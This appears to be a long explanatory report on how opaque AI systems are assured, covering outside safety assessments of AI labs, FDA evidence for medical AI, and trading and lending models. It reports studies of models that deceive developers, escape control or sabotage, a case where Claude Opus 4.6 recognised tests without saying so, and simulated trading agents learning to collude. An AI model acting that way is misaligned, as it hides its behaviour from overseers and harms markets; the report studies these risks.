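The two companies' terms on publication are closer. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets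 out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

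So readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, where before they had to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR can disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under OpenAI's terms with Transluce, the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one other body will see all of them.

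Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to call it an inspection.

A hospital or bank should take only limited assurance from any of these arrangements. The assessors are studying whether models deceive their developers or escape their control, and a model could pass both tests and still misread loan applications. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who says that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. A bank that builds a loan-assessment system on a language model therefore needs someone to inspect the whole system.

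It is also unclear what inspectors should check. Ajeya Cotra worries, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Auditors of AI risk have to rely much more on their own judgement than financial auditors, who have accounting rules to work from.

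### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is one way to give inspectors something definite to check. Britain requires operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to produce one. The writer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each, so that a reader can see what would make the conclusion fail.

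Suppose the lender wants its model to approve car loans of up to $9,000 without a loan officer. Its argument might depend on four smaller claims:

- The model rarely approves anyone whom a careful officer would refuse. The evidence is a test on 3,000 recent applications with no such approvals, which puts the rate below one in a thousand.
- New applications resemble the ones in the test. The evidence is weekly monitoring of both inputs and outcomes.
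- Unusual applications go to an officer. The evidence is a separate test of the applications that the model didn't refer.
- If all of that fails, the losses stay tolerable. The evidence is the cap of 100 approvals a day, together with an estimate of how long a fault could go unnoticed.

Writing the argument out exposes a weak point in the second claim, because the test result means little if the applications change. The lender also has to find out whether its checks miss the same faults. If two checks each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of faults will get past both, but if they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. A test and a monitoring programme that both rely on the same loan officer's opinion of who deserves a loan are likely to share his mistakes.

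AI developers already write arguments of this kind about catastrophic risk. METR's review of an early Anthropic risk report lists the evidence the company combined, including capability tests, an alignment audit, experiments on models with planted flaws, behaviour in public use, similarity to earlier models, and safeguards.

A safety case is useful partly because a reviewer can point to the step that fails. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. It agreed with the conclusion but found several of the smaller claims weak without more analysis. It was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed a different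 Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, and found that the original version didn't adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's main disagreement about Opus 4.6 was over the alignment tests, whose results might be misleading if the model recognised them. No amount of further testing would settle whether they were misleading, but evidence from inside the model could help. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built had detected that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. If researchers suppress this recognition and the model still behaves well, the developer has better reason to think the test results apply to real use.

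A hospital would best use internal evidence to support the claim that new patients resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Suppose its staff think there is a 20 percent chance that a scan-reading model relies on the type of scanner as a shortcut. They have a tool that detects nine in ten such shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, either the shortcut exists and the tool missed it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02) or there is no shortcut (0.8). The chance of a shortcut has then fallen to 0.02/0.82, or about 2 percent.

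This is a large gain from a tool that explains very little of the model. But the hospital has to know that the tool detects nine in ten, and researchers can measure that only on shortcuts they already know about, usually ones they planted. Natural shortcuts may be harder to find. For now, internal evidence is more useful for refuting a safety case than for completing one, because a shortcut found and confirmed by intervention is a definite problem.

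### How the methods compare

Most organisations will need several of these methods, because they fail for different reasons.

| Method | What it guarantees or provides | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | With no failures in n cases, a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence | Independent cases that match real use, and an unchanged model | Rare groups, repeated attempts, deliberate attacks, very low target rates |
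| Conformal prediction | The right answer is on the list at a chosen average rate | New cases come from the same source as the calibration cases | Poor coverage of some groups, distribution shift |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a range | Someone can state the property, and the proof matches the running software | Large networks, goals with no mathematical definition |
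| Silent trial | Results on local cases without exposing anyone to mistakes | Seeing the output wouldn't change what people do | Staff react to the output, or outcomes stay unknown |
| Staged release | Fewer people harmed by faults that appear early | Each stage is long and large enough to reveal faults | Rare or slow harms |
| Monitoring | Warning that inputs or performance have changed | Staff learn the right answers soon enough | Missing or late outcomes |
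| Referral | A person decides the uncertain cases | Mistakes are concentrated there, and the person does better | Confident mistakes, poor review |
| Caps | A maximum loss per day | Separate software enforces the limit | Slow detection, harms that the cap doesn't count |
| Outside inspection | A second judgement on the developer's evidence | Assessors have enough access, skill and independence | Narrow scope, redaction |
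| Safety case | An argument whose weak steps a reviewer can find | The smaller claims together support the main one | Missing hazards, checks that fail together |

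## Medicine: whether outcome testing is done

London's defence of opaque medical models depends on somebody testing them properly. The most convincing test is whether patients do better when doctors use the model, since a model can read scans accurately without changing who recovers. Researchers who searched for such tests of the AI devices on sale in the United States found almost none.

### Three devices out of 1,357

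By 5 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of each device. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched the medical literature for each device's name alongside outcomes such as death or readmission. They then looked for published papers on the registered trials.

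| Stage | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome was patients' health | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial collects its data after the study begins, while a retrospective one uses old records. For the last row, the patient outcomes that the researchers accepted were deaths, major illness such as strokes, hospital admissions, quality of life, symptoms and the ability to function. They didn't accept accuracy or similar substitutes, which were the main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials. Another three trials measured things like workflow, which left three that measured patient outcomes. "We did not expect three," one of the researchers told AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not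 tested on patient outcomes*.

Most of the trials were small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling no more than about 500 people. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had trials.

US rules explain much of this. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have been authorised the same way, so a series of devices can be authorised on the basis of one that nobody tested for its effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers pay for authorised devices whether or not they help, and that investors reward start-ups for getting authorisation. A company that runs a large trial takes on a cost its competitors avoid, and the result might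 be bad.

The figure of three is probably too low. The researchers couldn't open every FDA summary, and they didn't search systematically for unregistered studies or see companies' private ones. An earlier study that MedTech Dive covered in 2024 found 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials, but it counted any prospective testing, not only registered trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues also overcounted prospective trials, since their table lists four of the 34 as retrospective.

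It is also unclear how many of the 1,357 devices need an outcome trial, because the researchers didn't sort them by risk or by how much they decide without a doctor. Software that only sharpens an image, for example, has little need for a trial that measures deaths. The researchers also didn't compare AI with other medical devices, many of which also reach the market with little evidence. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) rightly says that the findings don't show the untested devices to be unsafe, but a hospital choosing between those devices can't tell which ones help.

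In a 2025 request for public comment, the FDA acknowledged that makers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in real use, according to Mondaq. The FDA's list of AI devices is still growing. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts it at 1,614 in September 2026, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives 1,451 for the end of 2025. The newest decision on the list is dated 29 June, so the FDA added about six devices a week between the end of 2025 and that date.

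### A trial with 105,934 women

Researchers in Sweden have gathered much better evidence than this on an opaque system. In the country's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI (HealthDay, 2026).

The AI, a commercial neural network called Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could see the software's output as they read.

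The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years for women who have had their last screening. The number of interval cancers is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening. A programme can find more cancers by picking up tumours that would never have harmed anyone, but that wouldn't reduce the number that turn up later with symptoms.

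| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | about 80% | about 74% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups, so false alarms were no more common in the AI group. AusDoc reports that the interval cancers in the AI group included 21 percent fewer large tumours and 27 percent fewer of the more aggressive subtypes.

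The 12 percent fall in interval cancers is weak evidence that AI reduces them. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 with double reading, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The true effect could plausibly be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial's designers had set out to show only that AI wasn't appreciably worse than double reading. AI met that standard, and it found more cancers with much less work.

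MASAI is the best support in medicine for the view that tested performance is enough. Its results are convincing without an explanation of why Transpara scored a mammogram 10, and the researchers were cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that they checked safety after the first 80,033 women and found that the AI group's detection rate had not fallen and that the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

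But the trial tested a combination of one program, Swedish radiologists and a rule about who reads what. Adding the software might not have the same effect in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The trial also hasn't shown that fewer women die of breast cancer, which would take many more years to establish.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early safety analysis from MASAI, but the trial seems to be missing from their count, even though the device it tested, Transpara, has FDA authorisation. Their table includes no trial run in only one country, other than the United States. If they had counted MASAI, they might have classed interval cancers as a stand-in for patients' health. Their count is therefore a poor guide to the best evidence in the field, though one excellent trial provides little evidence about the other 1,356 devices.

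### Why such trials are rare and soon out of date

The trial had to be enormous because interval cancers are rare, as are most outcomes that matter. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that every device should go through an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people after authorisation. Suppose a hospital model cuts deaths among patients from 5 to 4 percent, which would be a big success. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected result is 40 deaths against 50, and the trial would usually fail to distinguish the improvement from chance. It would need about 13,500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

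By the time such a trial ends, the company may be selling a different version of its software. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Researchers in Norway have since compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on old mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the two versions' results were nearly the same (44.5 and 45.0 percent).

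Version 2.1 is therefore probably at least as good, but this is inferred from old images, and the version was not tested in the randomised trial of 105,934 women. Testing, like explanation, has trouble keeping pace. A hospital can reduce the problem by repeating a cheap test on each version and saving the expensive trial for changes that someone judges large enough to matter.

### The sepsis alarm

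Epic, whose software stores patient records at many US hospitals, also supplied those hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals deployed it, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. The model had not gone through FDA review, so it is not among the 1,357 devices.

Wong and colleagues published the first large independent test in 2021, when the model was already in wide use. They ran the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they studied, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own figures had been between 0.76 and 0.83.

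A doctor who gets seven false alerts for every correct one may soon ignore them all. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can look accurate in old records while only flagging infections that doctors already suspect. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested only the predictions that Epic's model made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, and found that the model did about as well as chance.

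The original model was opaque mainly because Epic owned it and outsiders could not inspect it. Its mathematics was a form of logistic regression, a weighted sum of the kind that the 1990s pneumonia team chose because they could read it. Someone who saw antibiotic orders in the list of inputs could have quickly guessed the problem, but testing would still have been needed to find out how bad it was. The case is about equally strong evidence against secrecy and careless testing.

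### Whether explanations help doctors catch a bad model

If hospitals use poorly tested models, an explanation beside each answer might at least let doctors notice when the answer is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023).

Researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including x-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some cases they also saw a model's prediction, and half the clinicians saw it with a heat map of the x-ray. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia whatever their x-rays showed. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the image unrelated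 to pneumonia, so an alert clinician could have noticed the bias.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 points |

Out of 1,000 judgements, clinicians working alone would get 730 right. With the biased model they would get 617 right, and with its heat maps 639. The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the damage, and even that could easily be chance. (The plausible range for their effect ran from making things almost 3 points worse to making them about 7 points better.)

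A later experiment with a different design similarly found that explanations gave physicians little protection against bad AI advice. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, showed 220 physicians chest x-rays with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. As an explanation, some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw similar images from past patients. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8 percent accurate with the box and 85.3 percent accurate with the past images. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6 percent with the box and 26.1 percent with the past images.

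These results support Ghassemi's doubts about explaining single predictions from images. They don't cover other kinds of explanation, such as a line reading "age over 80: +40 percent", which would have exposed the pneumonia model's bias at once. The experiments also tested people judging one patient at a time, whereas DeGrave and colleagues found heat maps useful for auditing a model across many images.

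### What mechanistic research has added

Mechanistic interpretability would be more useful to such an auditor than to a doctor on a ward, but it has barely reached medicine. The field is small even outside medicine. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched one large database for publications from 2024 and found 23 for mechanistic interpretability and machine learning together, against 960 for interpretable machine learning. They warn that such searches miss a lot of work, because many researchers in the field publish on blogs.

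Some work since 2024 uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features people can name. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal and colleagues (2024) trained one on a network that processes chest x-rays. A language model described each feature, and the system assembled a radiology report from the descriptions of the active ones. A radiologist who doubts a sentence in the report can look up the feature that led to it and see other x-rays that activate that feature, but still has to judge whether the feature's description is right.

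In January 2026 Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente described their work on Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. By examining the model's internals, they found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they present as a new class of biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) for Alzheimer's. The model may be using a sign of the disease that doctors don't know about, and identifying it gives laboratories a hypothesis they can test without the model.

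Fragment length could also be a shortcut. The way a clinic stores and processes blood can change the lengths of the fragments, so a model might learn which clinic took the sample, much as the x-ray networks learned to recognise the hospital. The researchers learned what to check by looking inside Pleiades, but only tests on samples from other clinics can show whether it uses this shortcut. Looking inside the model is useful for research, but it doesn't replace a trial of any device that hospitals now use.

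### What the FDA proposes for generative AI

The next group of devices, those that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or similar content), will be harder to test. A program that scores mammograms has one kind of input and ten possible answers, while a chatbot that advises patients can receive any question and answer it in countless ways. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate these devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and changes no rules. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency has made draft guidance a top priority for the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

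According to MedTech Dive, the government says the FDA has not yet authorised any generative device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disputes this, citing an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, also describes that product as a conversational front end on a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as generative.

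Under the FDA's proposal, the amount of evidence a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A device that suggests putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would need little evidence, while one that advises on adjusting an insulin dose would need much more, even though both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the requirement.

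The tests themselves imitate the way doctors qualify. A device would first sit something like an exam, with up to ten parts. Among other things, it would have to recognise emergencies, admit uncertainty, calculate doses, stay within its intended use, and give consistent answers when someone rewords a question. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, by one or more of these methods:

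- running the device on real patients' past data
- running a silent trial
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- running a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA says it might not need a prospective study in every case, so a generative device could reach patients with no more outcome evidence than most of the 1,357 devices have. Before testing a device, a company also has to define what counts as passing. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to specify what a device with such variable answers is supposed to do.

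The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the exam periodically, have clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures a single version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. The argument has some merit, given how quickly MASAI's version went out of date. But Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade-off in practice, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well after sale.

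The sepsis model shows the risk of accepting monitoring in place of earlier testing. Hospitals had the records they needed to discover that the model missed two-thirds of cases, but it spread to more than half of them before anyone published that result. Monitoring is a fair substitute only if a named person is required to do it and a bad result means the device is withdrawn from use. So far, the FDA has only asked who should be responsible.

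Many of these devices will run on a language model that another company can update at any time. The FDA suggests that developers of such models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, such as where the training data came from and how the model tends to fail in healthcare. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that device makers would still have to evaluate the finished device.

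None of this requires anyone to explain how a model reaches its answers. Innolitics lists ten parts of the exam, and the one closest to such a requirement covers admitting uncertainty. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, an earlier FDA paper listed explainability among the things that new evaluation methods could describe. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who follows the agency, told MedTech Dive that generative models are moving past the point where anyone can see "completely under the hood".

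US law rewards explanation in one case. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA uses a similar idea in its new paper when it considers whether a user knows enough to evaluate an answer. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the heat map experiments don't test it directly. They are still a reason for caution, because a company that shows doctors its software's reasons may avoid FDA review on the assumption that doctors will notice when those reasons are bad.

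## Finance: whether past tests hold when markets change

A pattern in share prices can disappear once enough traders have found it, whereas a tumour looks the same on a scan however many hospitals use software to find it. A trading model's record is therefore a poorer guide to its future performance than a diagnostic model's. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff checked 97 published patterns that had predicted share returns. Profits were 26 percent lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. Chance findings can explain at most the first drop, and much of the further decline probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it.

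Markets also change for reasons unrelated to trading models. US inflation did not exceed 4 percent from 2009 to 2020 but reached 9 percent in 2022, so a model fitted to the earlier period had no data on inflation that high.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Some trading records were never as good as they looked, because firms try many strategies and keep the one that did best. Suppose a firm tests N worthless strategies on five years of prices. Each strategy's yearly return averages zero in the long run, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its five-year average has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points.

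If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average be this many standard deviations above zero:

E = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x. Any of the N strategies could have the best result, x, and the other N − 1 would all have to fall below x.

| Strategies tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent yearly return of the best |
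|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 17.2% |

After 1,000 tries, the firm has a strategy that seems to have earned 14.5 percent a year. An investor who saw only that strategy would calculate that a worthless strategy had about one chance in 1,700 of doing so well. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 worthless strategies would do so well is about 45 percent, and the best one's expected return next year is still zero.

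Lengthening the test lowers the best strategy's apparent return only slowly. The firm would need about 42 years of prices to bring it down to 5 percent, and the early decades of that data would come from a market that no longer exists.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014 that firms compare a strategy's past performance not with zero but with the best result expected by chance from N worthless strategies, where N is the number the firm tried. This requires an honest count, and a researcher who discarded 900 failures may not have kept a list. Variants of one idea also count for less than independent strategies, so someone has to estimate how much they overlap. Firms can instead set aside some data for a final test, but this works properly only once, because if a firm revises a strategy after it fails, that data has become part of the search.

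A further problem with language models is that one trained on text from 2025 has read about the crash of March 2020, so it may trade very well in a test on 2020 prices without any ability to predict. Testing on live markets avoids this problem, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, cites a benchmark that tests them this way. But live tests are slow. A strategy that truly earns 5 percent a year, with the same 10-point variation, needs about 16 years to show a profit two standard deviations above zero.

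An explanation of why a strategy should make money could help here. If a model profits because index funds have to buy certain shares on a known date, the firm has a reason to expect the profit to continue and knows what would end it. But anyone can invent a plausible explanation after seeing a strategy work. The explanation is much more convincing if it predicts something the firm hasn't yet checked, such as larger profits when index funds have more to buy.

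### What trading limits prevent

Because a good record is weak evidence that a trading model will keep working, firms and regulators also restrict what the model can do. Software separate from the model checks each order before it reaches the exchange and blocks any that are too large or priced too far from the market. Firms usually add loss limits, which stop a strategy after it has lost a set amount.

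EU rules in force since 2018 require firms to test trading algorithms away from live markets, then introduce them with preset limits on things like order sizes and positions. Staff must monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Every year, firms must review their systems and test whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but the rules don't require anyone to explain each trade.

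In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes. The broker's chief executive certifies the controls each year. The rule is less specific than the EU's about testing the algorithm itself. The brokers' self-regulator covers that testing mainly through guidance.

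Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 when such controls failed. Its software sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The cause was old code that an update had accidentally reactivated, not a learned model. A working limit on the firm's total position would have prevented most of the loss.

Limits are much less useful against a model that is slightly wrong all the time. Suppose a strategy loses an average of $200 a trade and makes 20,000 trades a day. Every order is normal in size and price, and the daily loss of $4 million is within a $5 million limit. After ten days the firm has lost $40 million without exceeding any limit, unless it also limits losses over longer periods.

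### Many firms selling at once

Limits that protect one firm can also harm the others, even when every limit works as designed. Suppose ten firms hold the same share. The first firm's loss limit makes it sell when the price has fallen 3 percent, the second firm's at 4 percent, and so on up to 12 percent for the tenth. Each firm's selling lowers the price by another 1 percent of its starting value. A fall of 3 percent makes the first firm sell, which takes the fall to 4 percent and makes the second firm sell. By the time all ten have sold, the price is down 13 percent.

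In August 2007, several funds that used computer models to trade US shares lost heavily over three days while the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT later argued that one or more funds had probably sold in a hurry, causing losses at funds with similar holdings and making them sell too. Each fund could have understood its own model perfectly without knowing how many others held the same shares.

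Learned models could make this more common if many firms use the same data or rent the same model. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations among the main risks from AI, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

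These are assessments of what could happen, and neither body reported that AI had caused a crisis. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34 percent said they understood them completely. In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter.

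### Traders that learn not to compete

Models can also harm a market by learning to cooperate. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders have private information about an asset's value and choose how aggressively to trade on it. A trader who buys heavily makes more money at first, but moves the price and leaves less profit for everyone.

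The traders use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and reward. Each keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. The traders can't communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, and made more than they would have by competing.

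This happened in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading, so the price revealed whether someone had traded aggressively. The traders learned to respond by trading aggressively too, which meant it was no longer worthwhile to do so first. People who deliberately fix prices use the same kind of threat.

When random trading made prices noisier, the traders traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. In an invented example, aggressive trading earns $12 on average but varies a lot, while cautious trading earns a steady $10. After some early bad luck with aggressive trading, a trader might estimate that it earns only $7 and switch to cautious trading. The trader then rarely tries aggressive trading again, so the estimate stays too low. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because a trader that overestimates an action keeps taking it and soon corrects the estimate.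 Traders that share this flaw all drift towards caution. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the first route "artificial intelligence".

Prices in these markets reflected less of what the traders knew, which made the prices less useful to everyone else. Trading limits wouldn't catch the collusion, because cautious orders are small. US competition law would also be hard to apply, because its ban on price-fixing requires an agreement and these traders never made one. Inspecting a single model wouldn't be enough either. A Q-learning table is completely readable, but in the noisy case it would show only that the trader prefers small orders. The researchers could identify collusion because they had built the market and could calculate what competing traders would have earned. A regulator can't calculate that precisely for a real market.

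The simulations don't show that real trading firms collude. They used a few simple traders that had a very long time to learn in a market whose rules never changed, while real markets have many participants and change constantly. More capable models might need less time to learn. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a paper reporting that better prompts can produce stable collusion among language-model agents.

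### Reasons for a refused loan

Trading firms rarely have to explain an order to anyone, but US lenders owe an explanation to every applicant they refuse. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them within 60 days. Saying only that the applicant didn't meet the lender's standards isn't specific enough.

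Lenders that use complex models typically produce the reasons in four steps:

1. Choose a comparison, such as the average applicant or a typical approved one.
2. Calculate how much each input raised this applicant's risk relative to the comparison, often with Shapley values.
3. Combine related inputs and match them to plain phrases, such as "too many recent credit enquiries".
4. Send the applicant the largest few.

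The car-loan applicant, with four enquiries, one year at the address and a 30 percent debt share, has an estimated risk of 14.2 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the average applicant. Shapley values attribute 4.5 points of the difference to enquiries, 4.5 to length of residence and 1 to debts, so the letter would list the first two and perhaps the third.

The reasons a lender gives for a refusal depend on whom it compares the applicant with. Suppose the lender instead uses someone it recently approved, with two enquiries, one year at the address and a 45 percent debt share. Both people have lived at their address for a year, so length of residence can't explain the difference. The refused applicant's debt share is lower, which counts in their favour. That leaves enquiries as the only reason. Both letters would be based on correct calculations from the same model, but they would give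 the applicant different ideas about what to change.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the statute and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons.

That duty is the best support for Amodei's claim that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, but the claim is wrong about opaque models in general. US law doesn't ban any type of model, and lenders can use large collections of decision trees that nobody could follow by hand, as long as they can accurately identify the principal reasons for a decision. When a model has a few dozen named inputs, lenders have workable ways to do this, though the choice of comparison is somewhat arbitrary.

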